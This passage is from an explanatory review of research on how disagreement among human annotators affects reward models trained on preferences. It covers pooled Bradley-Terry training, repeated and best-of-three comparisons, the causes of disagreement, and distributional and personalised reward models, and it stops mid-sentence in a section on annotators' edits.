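Developers usually train one reward model on everybody's choices, which means the disagreement has to end up somewhere in its scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context: anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks replies by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. The Borda count of a reply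 is its average chance of winning against the alternatives when a randomly chosen annotator judges:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

where $N$ is the number of replies. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which all pairs are equally common. We can see why it holds from how the model fits the data. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each reply matches the number in the data. The model always predicts more wins for a reply with a higher score, so the order of the scores must be the order of the wins.

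Borda count ignores how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

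Pooled scores rank replies by average value if people's deviations from that average are independent across replies and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each one. Random slips may meet this condition, but differences that arise because a minority badly needs some information do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which pooled scores put some replies in the wrong order even though the majority prefers the reply with the higher average value in every pair.

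A better algorithm would not solve this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot, in general, reveal even the ranking of replies by average reward, extending earlier results by Siththaranjan and colleagues and others. In the college example, suppose 80% of students are 1.1 points better off without the grant information, and 20% are 7 points better off with it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, students in the larger group choose the reply without it 75% of the time and students in the smaller group almost never do, so that reply wins about 60% of comparisons. It would also win about 60% if every student preferred it by 0.4 points. Yet average reward favours including the information by about 0.5 points in the first population and omitting it by 0.4 in the second.

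In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths. The first four rows of the table give their rewards and the average. The last row follows from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group with a mild preference for medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
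| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward and nobody strongly wants it, but it wins slightly more comparisons than the others, so pooled training ranks it first. The margin is tiny, but more data would only confirm the ranking.

The pooled ranking can also depend on which options the developer compared most often. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the pooled ranking for 306 of the questions and the top-ranked option for 136. These results come from an assumed choice model rather than real preference training, but they suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived examples.

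Average reward is a debatable target in any case. Shirali and colleagues say that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The units are also a problem, because a large difference in reward in a Bradley-Terry model means that someone chooses very consistently. Averaging therefore gives a decisive person more influence than a hesitant one who may care just as much.

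### How much more do we learn by linking answers?

Developers can do better if they know which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two comparisons from each annotator are enough to estimate how widely rewards vary between annotators, and they use this estimate to make an approximate correction to direct preference optimization. In a simulation with three groups, the uncorrected method favoured a compromise in the middle, and the correction moved it towards the options with the highest average reward.

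An exact method exists if every type of person judges every pair, and it works by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick A})}{P(\text{all pick B})} = e^{\,\text{sum of the types' reward differences}}$$

so unanimous choices reveal the sum of the differences, and therefore the average. Shirali and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or mid-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

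Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, any method that trains the language model directly on such choices, without separate reward models, must discard every pair on which people disagree if it is to converge on the right answer as the data grows. Developers could instead train a reward model for each type and average the scores afterwards, but this takes more computing and storage.

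Repeated answers to the same question are another way to recover average reward, though two per person are not enough in general. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, showed that one comparison per person can fail to identify the option with the highest average value, however many people take part. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats would suffice. If someone picks A with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry difference in reward is

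$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that A wins $k$ comparisons in a row, so a developer can estimate each term from winning streaks. For someone who picks A 80% of the time, the true difference is 1.39. The first term gives 0.60, the first two give 0.90 and the first five give 1.24. With one answer per person, a developer can estimate only the first term, and each time people repeat the comparison, the developer can estimate one more.

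Because the error shrinks exponentially, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average reward between two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case. Halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats for each person and task, but it also requires about four times as many people and tasks. Estimating each person's reward difference and averaging the results is much less efficient, because the number of repeats grows as $1/\Delta^2$. Aiyer and Shao's best method stops after a random number of repeats and gives long streaks extra weight to compensate. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average.

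All of this again assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, which is less plausible for the tenth answer than for the second. It would also require collecting data differently. Aiyer and Shao point to a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, which contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average.

### What a choice among three replies adds

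Anonymous answers can reveal more if people pick the best of three replies instead of the better of two. Suppose there are two frank replies and one evasive one, and annotators split 50 to 50 on every pair. Those splits can't show whether people who like one frank reply also tend to like the other, but choices among all three can. If the same people like both frank replies, about half of all annotators will choose the evasive reply, and the rest will divide between the frank ones. If people who like one frank reply are no more likely than anyone else to like the other, each reply will get about a third of the choices.

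*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It assumes that the values people attach to replies follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each reply and a correlation for each pair. With three or more replies, infinitely many such distributions fit the same pairwise choices. Having people choose the best of three replies identifies both the averages and the correlations, apart from shifts and changes of scale that never affect anyone's choices.

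Correlations are useful for personalisation, because a developer can use them to predict from one choice what else a person will like. But they might reflect changes within each person rather than stable differences between people. If everyone were in the mood for frankness on some days and not on others, a single best-of-three choice from each annotator would produce the same pattern as two groups with stable preferences. Developers would need repeated choices from the same annotators to tell these apart.

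### Stable differences that are not about values

Suppose a developer does all this and finds that half the annotators firmly prefer the frank reply and half the evasive one. The two camps may still care about the same things. One may believe that blunt news makes patients give up on treatment, while the other believes that it helps them plan. Or the instructions may ask for the more "helpful" reply, and some annotators may read "helpful" as informative and others as comforting.

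Saravanan and colleagues explicitly include differences like these in persistent disagreement. Their $\tau$ measures any stable difference between annotators, including different standards for judging replies and different readings of the task. Instructions can also create such differences. In a dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues examine, raters judged some pairs by which reply was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all the pairs has no information about which question a rater was answering. Repeating the comparison would not reveal any of these causes, because an annotator with a firm belief or a fixed understanding of the word will give the same answer each time.

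## What do annotators actually disagree about?

Even when two annotators firmly prefer different replies, their choices don't show why. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for reasons by reading the replies that annotators disagreed about in two datasets used to train reward models. The most common cause they identified was the length of the answer.

### Length, format and unclear requests

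The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four annotators, from a pool of 189, compared each pair and could call a tie or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs and used roughly 1,000 crowdworkers. Three to five of them scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different replies and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other.

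To work out the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check their agreement, which was moderate. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
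| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One reply described the database in the first person and the other imitated its command line. Both interpretations are reasonable, so a clarifying question might have prevented the disagreement.

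Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the annotators. Almost any two replies differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find a plausible cause even if an annotator clicked at random. None of the ten categories is for carelessness. Annotators also have to guess what an unseen user wanted, so two people who both like short answers might disagree about the necklace because they guessed differently about the buyer.

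How much of the disagreement is about values depends partly on what we count as a value. Some people care about getting short answers, but a chatbot can give them to one user without affecting anyone else. Disagreement about whether a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet, another question in MultiPref, is closer to what people usually mean by a moral disagreement. At least a quarter of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref involved a refusal, compared with at most 8% in HelpSteer2, where none of those refusals were on safety grounds. This is probably because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a dataset that Anthropic collected to study harmlessness. So the share of disagreements about moral questions may depend more on which prompts the developers chose than on the annotators.

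Choosing a winner can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged replies as acceptable or unacceptable, with three people judging three replies to each of 107 prompts. If the prompt asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, a participant could accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three replies won majority acceptance. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have given the same result for about 80% of prompts. But because the average participant accepted about two replies out of three, two people who pick different winners may each find the other's choice acceptable.

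### Answers without a settled preference

Some annotators may have no preference to disagree about. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to put something on the form.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a confusing task or a lapse of attention.
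- A **genuine preference** reflects a real attitude, though the person may not have fully settled it.

They applied these types to 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's very different scores for a polite greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences, four were artifacts and one was a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares apply only to answers that were already inconsistent. The classification also relied heavily on content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, mainly because the researchers could not think of a preference someone might have about them. None of the four cases with moral or political content were, but four is too few to learn much about values from.

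In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched the dataset for pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. They found three pairs, which gave 281 comparisons. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

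A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one pair, both requests ask how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but the first adds "without exploiting them" and the second instead asks for detailed steps. Someone could reasonably rate the second request as more harmful.

An unstable answer can still reflect things the person cares about, such as both balance and candour in a reply about Kanye West. If someone picks reply A in 75% of contexts, that frequency measures a weak preference, and a developer could reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they are concerned that the same treatment doesn't work for the other cases. Collecting more answers from someone with no preference won't reveal one, and if the answers depend on the wording, their average depends on which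 wordings the developer happened to use.

Stable answers can mislead too, if one annotator always reads "helpful" as informative and another as comforting or practical. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, because the same question measures different things in different people. A developer who mistakes this for a difference in values may build a personalised model when they should have asked clearer questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether particular questions work differently for different groups. HelpSteer2's annotators scored overall helpfulness, so some of their disagreement could have this cause.

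### Does removing inconsistent annotators help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. It would be easy to read this as showing that unreliable people decide nearly a fifth of the verdicts. But the result doesn't use repeated answers or the reworded pairs. It uses a score that compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, with how much they vary in general:

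$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

A low score means the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme. That is a sign of consistency only if the requests deserve similar ratings, and in PluriHarms they often don't. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request that ranged from benign to unmistakably harmful, then selected 150 requests that covered the whole range.

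Suppose there are two themes, each with a mild request and a dangerous one.

| | Child harm, mild | Child harm, dangerous | Privacy, mild | Privacy, dangerous | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates by topic | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rates by danger | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 | Above 1 |

The second person is paying closer attention to what each request asks for, but the score treats them as the unreliable one.

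This could also explain why annotators with below-median inconsistency scores rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But people who treat every request on an alarming topic as dangerous would tend to get low inconsistency scores and give high harm ratings. If so, removing everyone else would remove the ratings of people who distinguish more carefully between requests, along with any noise. The data don't show which explanation is right.

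The size of the effect is also unclear. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% matches the two counts combined, or the first count alone if the analysis covered only about 91 requests.

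### Going back to the annotators

A more direct way to learn whether people disagree by mistake is to let them talk. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks: deciding whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and deciding, using a written definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed a case in two rounds of text chat. Each worker then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same label.

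The reasons workers gave for a disagreement predicted whether they resolved it. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were 88% lower when everyone in a group called the case a matter of personal taste than when no one did. The odds were 77% lower for unclear definitions and also 77% lower for contradictory evidence in the text. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. The type of task mattered less than we might expect, as groups were not significantly less likely to agree about sarcasm than about places.

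Discussion also made workers more accurate on the 25 sentences with a known answer. Reconsidering the case alone did not, and neither did seeing that others disagreed, though only about 25 people took part in each of those comparisons. Groups with an initial majority ended up agreeing with it only about half the time, so dissenters were not just giving in. This suggests that some of the original disagreement came from details people had missed or definitions they had misread. Agreement after a discussion is harder to interpret when the question has no known answer, such as how frank to be with an ill person, because people might have corrected a mistake, changed what they value or grown tired of arguing.

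In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead had people judge their own earlier answers. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label and had to explain each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations with names removed and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it stood by their own explanation.

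For example, one statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the other was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. On rereading, they rejected their own explanation, presumably because the two prices could be the low and high ends of the same range. Nobody else had chosen that label, so it counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

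Annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, they had given 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing explanations that their own writers rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of that second increase is automatic, because discarding unpopular labels leaves the ones people agree on. Items still had an average of 1.28 different labels, down from 1.76, so they often kept more than one.

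*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to separate difficult items from stable differences between annotators, and points out that people wrote their explanations while labelling rather than reconstructing their reasons later. The method is still a limited test of values. Annotators read one another's explanations before judging their own, so a rejection may mean that someone else persuaded them. Research on choice blindness also shows that people can defend choices they never made. And logical implication has firmer standards than most questions about how a chatbot should behave, so an annotator who rejects an old answer about frankness may have spotted a mistake or may feel differently now.

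### Offensive and unsafe content

Values should be easier to find in disagreements about offensive content, and the words that annotators highlight offer a clue. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that supported their choice. Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and for 43% of these they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Among pairs of annotators who split this way, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones.

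Muhumuza and colleagues argue that these annotators noticed the same content but applied different thresholds. That makes careless reading less likely, but the annotators may still have understood the word "hateful" differently, or guessed differently about whether a slur was a joke. In the other 57% of disputed posts, at least one annotator called the post normal, so most of the disagreement was about whether anything was wrong with the post at all.

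HateXplain doesn't include the annotators' backgrounds, which could show whether their differences follow any pattern. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early attempt to supply such information for chatbot safety ratings. Large and diverse groups of raters gave more than 2.5 million ratings to 1,340 conversations. The dataset's creators caution that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

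In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues asked their 100 raters about their demographics, moral views, personality and online experience. People who had seen more toxic content online or used social media more often rated requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ratings. Random clicking alone would not produce these patterns, so at least some of the disagreement seems persistent.

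But the patterns are weak. Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that the design limits how much traits can explain, because the requests were deliberately varied and account for most of the variation. A developer who knew someone's gender, education and politics would still know very little about how they would judge a particular request.

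A link between annotators' backgrounds and their judgments doesn't show that they disagree about values. People who have experienced more abuse online may care more about preventing harm, or they may have a better idea of how much harm a request could lead to. Much of the variation in PluriHarms also remains unexplained. It could come from individual differences that the questionnaires missed or from people answering inconsistently, and researchers would need to ask the same people about the same requests again to separate the two.

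## What do models that keep disagreement recover?

Developers can build disagreement into the model instead of averaging annotators' judgments. The model can predict a range of scores for each reply, predict each annotator's judgment separately, or infer groups of annotators and predict what each group prefers.

| What the model predicts | What it needs | What it returns | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
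| A range of scores | Comparisons, which can be anonymous | An average score and a variance for each reply | Scores follow a chosen shape, usually a bell curve |
| Each annotator's judgment | Judgments linked to annotators | A prediction for each person | People are similar enough that a few labels reveal what a new person prefers |
| What each group prefers | Comparisons, usually linked to annotators | A reward model for each group, and how far each group's model applies | There are a fixed number of groups, which the developer chooses |

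### A range of scores for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the range-of-scores approach distributional preference learning. In their mean-and-variance reward model, reply A has an average score $\mu_A$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$. Each judgment draws a score for each reply from a normal distribution, and the higher draw wins. The chance of preferring A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

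where $\Phi$ converts a number into a probability, with $\Phi(0) = 50\%$ and $\Phi(1) = 84\%$. The loss is the same negative logarithm as in Bradley-Terry training, applied to this probability.

Suppose reply A's average score is 1 point higher than reply B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. When an annotator picks B, the loss is 2.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so training on contested pairs tends to increase the variance. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a contested pair only by giving the two replies similar scores, which is also how it represents two replies that everyone finds equally good.

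Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the reply itself:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across replies}}{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across replies} + \text{average } \sigma^2}$$

This figure was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness and 0.53 for one trained on both. A variant that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores showed the same pattern, with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower figures for mixed data show that the models detected the mixture. But a developer with only one dataset would have nothing to compare its figure with, and 0.53 was the result for mixed data in one variant and for harmlessness alone in the other. The researchers also knew what they had mixed.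 Without that knowledge, a low figure might equally come from disagreement between two political camps or from annotators clicking carelessly.

It is harder to predict which pairs people will disagree about. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. For ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as a prediction of disagreement. These models had AUROCs of 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

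The best distributional models scored 0.62 and 0.65, a gain of about 0.16 on each dataset, and chose the preferred reply about as accurately as ordinary models. They still put the two pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues' original loss scored only 0.55 and 0.57. Zhang and colleagues' version also used annotators' ties and the strength of their preferences, so part of the improvement probably came from collecting this extra information.

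### Why comparisons need anchors

Comparisons between replies cannot show how much people disagree about a reply. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every average score and standard deviation by the same number does not change the predicted choices. For example, a gap of 1 point between two replies' average scores, with standard deviations of 0.5, predicts a 92% win rate for the higher-scoring reply, and so does a gap of 4 points with standard deviations of 2.

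Their solution is to add two labels for each reply, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. If a reply has average $r$ and standard deviation $s$, the chance that a judgment puts it above a threshold $t$ is

$$P(\text{above } t) = \Phi\left(\frac{r - t}{s}\right)$$

Two thresholds give two equations for two unknowns, the average and the standard deviation. Suppose 84% of judgments put a reply above a threshold of −1 and 50% put it above a threshold of 1. Half the judgments fall on each side of 1, so the average must be 1, and the standard deviation must then be 2.

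People could supply these anchor labels, but existing datasets rarely include them, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other AI models. They scored each reply with an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model, then used the thresholds to sort the replies into low, middle and high. With anchors from the reward model, a small model trained on MultiPref improved from 73% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two replies. Using half of the anchor labels gave most of the benefit.

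This is good evidence that anchors improve reward models, but weaker evidence that the variances measure human disagreement. The proof assumes that the anchor labels come from the same spread of judgments as the comparisons. A single score from one AI judge can't show how people differ, so the estimated variance may partly reflect how hard that judge's score is to predict. The judge's quality scores could also raise accuracy by themselves.

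### A prediction for each person

Even a correctly predicted variance doesn't show who will take which side. Predicting that requires data on which judgments came from the same person. The multi-annotator classifier that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published in 2022 uses one network to process a text and a separate output to predict each annotator's label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) borrows techniques from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film they haven't seen. Its model predicts how every annotator in a dataset would rate a new online comment for toxicity. The model's average error for individuals was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on aggregated ratings.

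Those annotators had all contributed training data. A chatbot also has to serve people who haven't, so recent studies test reward models on new people who first supply a few comparisons. Several methods use the same small set of base scores for everyone and learn only how much weight each person puts on them. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the starting weights so that a small adjustment suits a new person. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an initial model of the person to predict how they would label extra replies, keeps the confident labels and trains again. The table shows how often each method predicted a new person's choice.

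| Data | Method | Comparisons from each new person | One model for everyone | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena | Xu and colleagues | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Choices between summaries of Reddit posts | Cai and colleagues | 50 | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | Those in about three conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |

The gains are one to three points, and the Chatbot Arena results varied by two to three points between runs. Xu and colleagues also reached about 70% on the Reddit summaries. Their reported gain there is larger, mainly because their shared model scored only 64% to 65%.

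Researchers don't agree on how many labels are enough. In tests of another method, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 60% accuracy with one comparison per person, 65% with two and 73% with three. A fourth brought no improvement. Even a dozen is more than many users provide. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only users who had given at least five comparisons, and even among them the median user had given 7 in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

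A method can beat a shared model just by estimating better what people have in common, without learning anything about individuals. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* by splitting each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a larger dataset from which they took 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the full model beat the reward model it was built on by three points, but removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

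The researchers also predicted each person's choices with preferences fitted to someone else. On both datasets, this worked as well as using the person's own. Adding a personal part to the model lowered accuracy for new people by about one point with 5 comparisons and made no difference with more.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In simulated data with opposed preferences, a person's own fitted preferences outperformed a stranger's by 40 points. Adding an artificial preference to PRISM raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. So the real datasets probably contain no personal preferences that are both that strong and easy to read from the model's representation of a reply. But that representation came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and the model may have discarded features that matter only to some people. The test therefore can't rule out preferences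 that are weaker or take a different form.

People with unusual views may be the hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings. The more an annotator disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that annotator's ratings. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of its maximum. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. The researchers interpret the results as a bias towards popular opinions, but careless annotators would produce the same pattern, because random answers disagree with other people's and can't be predicted.

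Cai and colleagues found that their method was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. Some of this low accuracy is luck, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model had these people's preferences backwards. If the model were truly 65% accurate for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still average about 43%.

### Groups as a compromise

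If individuals supply too little data, a developer can pool data from people who seem alike. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) assigns each annotator to one cluster and trains a reward model for each cluster. Other methods describe a person as a mixture of several typical users. The evidence that pooling helps is mixed. In Cai and colleagues' tests on PRISM, PAL, one of these mixture methods, scored 61.4% for new people, below the shared model's 64.2%. *P-GenRM* had more success. Adding 50 typical users to a model that already used each person's own comparisons raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 67.5% on PRISM. Adding more than 50 brought no further improvement.

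The groups a model recovers may not correspond to groups of people. *MiCRo* (2025) treats each judgment as coming from one of several hidden groups. The developer sets the number of groups, and the mix of groups depends on the prompt. Two judgments from the same person can therefore belong to different groups, and a group might reflect a mood or a way of reading the instructions.

### What a jury or a degree of caution adds

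Suppose one of these models predicts perfectly which annotators will prefer the frank reply to the ill person. Its predictions would be the same whether the two camps had different values or only different beliefs about how patients react to blunt news. If only their beliefs differ, the developer should probably look for medical evidence instead of giving each camp the reply it likes.

We also can't tell from the weights in a personalised model what someone cares about most. If their score for a reply is $3f + d$, where $f$ is frankness and $d$ is detail, we could say they care mostly about frankness. But the same score equals $2(f + d) + (f - d)$, so we could also say they mainly want replies that are both frank and detailed. Eldagla and colleagues show that comparisons can't distinguish such descriptions when the weights are unrestricted.

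Predicting a disagreement also doesn't determine how to handle it. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots. For 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests. A developer could use the same predictions to make a chatbot refuse whenever anyone would object, or to let each user decide.

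Jury learning requires the developer to make this kind of choice openly. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who match it, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. Suppose 40% of healthy people and 80% of patients prefer the frank reply, and the system predicts this correctly. A jury that is 10% patients favours the evasive reply by 56% to 44%, while a jury that is half patients favours the frank one by 60% to 40%.

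When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, the moderators included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implied. Their juries changed 14% of the verdicts on comments. The predictions for individual annotators stayed the same, so the changes came from the moderators' views about who should have a say. One argument for giving more seats to people who are often harassed online is that they bear more of the harm, but this is a moral argument that toxicity ratings can't confirm. Extra seats help only if the model predicts those jurors' opinions well, which is doubtful if their opinions are unusual.

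Developers can also use a range of scores to be cautious, by ranking replies by the low end of their range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of prompts. A distributional model did so for 32% when it ranked replies by their average score. That fell to 13% when it ranked them by their 1st percentile, the score that 99% of a reply's predicted scores exceed. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%.

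Most people would welcome that result, but the choice of the 1st percentile as the right degree of caution didn't come from the comparisons. The comparisons also don't determine which reply is the cautious one. In the college example, suppose that leaving out the grant information is worth 0 to everyone. Including it is then worth −1.1 to most students and 7 to those who need the grant, so a cautious developer leaves it out. Now suppose that, for the students who need the grant, including the information is worth 0 and leaving it out is worth −7. Every student would make the same choices, but the cautious developer would include it. To choose between these descriptions, someone has to decide whether a student who never hears about the grant has missed a benefit or suffered a loss.

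## What does a correction add to a choice?

Suppose an annotator wants a seriously ill person to get a frank, brief reply. She can't show this by choosing between reply A, which is frank but detailed, and reply B, which is brief but not frank. If she can edit A, she can cut the detail. Her edit shows which part of A she objected to and produces a reply she wasn't offered. Editing also takes effort, so the change presumably mattered to her.

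### What an edit implies

The simplest response model for edits assumes that people make a change only when it is worth the trouble. Suppose changing reply $y$ to $y'$ costs $c$ for each unit of distance between them, and $v$ is the worth of a reply to the person. An edit then implies

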